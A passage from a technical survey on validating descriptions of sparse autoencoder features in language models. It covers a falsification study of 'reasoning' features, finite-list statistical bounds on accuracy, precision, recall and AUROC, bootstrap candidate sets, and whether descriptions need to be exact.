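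*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to refute descriptions of features. It tests features that supposedly represent reasoning, which researchers often find by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then tested them in two stages.

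The researchers first inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, such as "Wait" or "Let", into texts without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this strongly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. They then examined features that had not responded. A language model proposed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but no longer activated it. None of the features they analysed met all their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

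The criteria were strict, since they required a feature's activity to be completely unaffected by changes of wording. The result also does not rule out that the models represent reasoning in some other way, for example across many features at once. But it is decisive about what a single feature is active on, because one reproducible counterexample refutes "active exactly on reasoning", however well that description separates two collections of text.

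A search of this kind therefore cannot fully replace an equivalence query, because it can return a counterexample to a description but cannot confirm that the description is right.

### Statistical guarantees for a list of candidates

Yan and colleagues bound how far a description's score on random samples can be from its true score, for methods that choose the best description from a fixed list. They assume that the list C of candidate concepts is finite and that the test inputs are independent samples from one distribution. A concept here is any function that gives each input the probability that the concept is present.

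Suppose the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the concept and the feature give the same yes-or-no answer. With n test inputs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by at most

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof applies a standard bound to each candidate with a risk of δ/|C|, so the total risk is at most δ. The candidate with the highest measured accuracy is then at most 2r worse than the best candidate. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the chosen candidate is within 4.6 percentage points of the best.

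For a given r, the number of texts needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so the list can be enormous. It could contain every automaton with at most three states over GPT-2's vocabulary, and about 156 million texts would give the same r. But the guarantee covers only how the chosen candidate compares with the others on the list, so if none of them describes the feature well, the chosen one won't either.

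Rare concepts weaken the guarantee for some scores. AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on a random input with the concept than on one without it. Its bound has an extra factor ρ(1 − ρ) in the denominator under the root, where ρ is the concept's frequency. For recall, only inputs with the concept count towards the sample size, and for precision, only inputs that activate the feature count. With the same 1,000 candidates and 10,000 texts, and a feature active on 5% of texts, the possible errors are:

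| Score | Concept in 5% of texts | Concept in 0.1% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| precision | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| recall | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| AUROC | 0.106 | 0.728 |

All four scores lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.728 makes a score almost meaningless. Reducing the AUROC error for the rarer concept to 0.023 would take about ten million texts.

Accuracy seems to avoid the problem only because it hardly depends on rare cases. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that is active on 5% of inputs and a concept present in 0.1%. As a description of the neuron, the concept has an accuracy of 95.1%, although it is present in only 1.8% of the inputs that activate the neuron. Describing the neuron as never active would score 95%. In their simulations, accuracy estimates converged fastest in this setting, but to a value that is almost useless as a measure of the description.

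The second method measures how much the chosen concept depends on the particular test inputs. It draws 100 new datasets of the same size from the original one, with repetition allowed (a technique called the bootstrap), and chooses a concept on each. It then outputs a set of candidate concepts, adding the most frequent choices first until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. They further assume that the right concept is on the original list and that its true score exceeds every rival's by some margin Δ. If a single run usually picks the right concept, the set probably contains it, because only a few runs picked concepts outside the set.

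The margin is hard to guarantee when two descriptions rarely disagree. If they differ on one text in a thousand, their accuracies differ by at most 0.001. By the bound above, reliably picking the better one from 1,000 candidates can then take about 21 million random texts, but a learner who knows a text on which they differ needs only one query to choose between them. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same inputs. If "twitter" never appears with a web address in the original dataset, it never does in any of the 100 copies.

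Yan and colleagues tested the method only on image networks. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the sets needed to cover 90% of the runs contained an average of 2.1 concepts with one identification method and 3.1 with another. The test images therefore often left several descriptions possible, even for a single neuron and a single method.

A more recent paper, Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, describes tests that remain valid whenever the researcher stops collecting data and that limit the share of false discoveries across many features. The tests remove a feature to see whether some behaviour depends on it, so they provide evidence about what the feature does but do not check a description of when it is active.

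### How exact a description needs to be

Many uses do not require an exact description. Someone who wants to find features about multithreading among hundreds of thousands needs short labels to search, and can then examine the few that match. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of GPT-2 features and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature and a similar phrase that would not. The participants could often do this, and on 9 of 12 features they did at least as well with a semantic regex as with an English description. The researchers chose features with accurate descriptions, so the study is evidence that a good approximation is useful, but provides little evidence about how often the pipeline produces one.

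Exactness can make a description worse for a human reader. A person can read a list of 100 skip-gram rules but not an automaton with 10³⁰ states. Much of an exact description might also concern strings on which the activation barely exceeds the threshold. A sparse autoencoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, so errors on weakly activating strings usually occur where the feature contributes little to the reconstruction.

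The counterargument is that rare cases can be the ones that matter. Yan and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its neurons seems to detect cloudy areas in the lung but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the markings and cloudy areas almost always occur together in the test data, the wrong description scores nearly as well as the right one, and doctors at another hospital may trust the model for a reason that does not apply there. Friedman and colleagues also argue that a full description must include absence rules, even if the distractors are rare in natural text.

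Both positions can be right because they concern different sources of input. An average score is enough if future texts resemble the test texts and no single error would do great harm, but not if someone chooses inputs to exploit an error. For example, if a filter used the web-address feature to detect links, its average accuracy would help little against someone who had learned to add the word "twitter".
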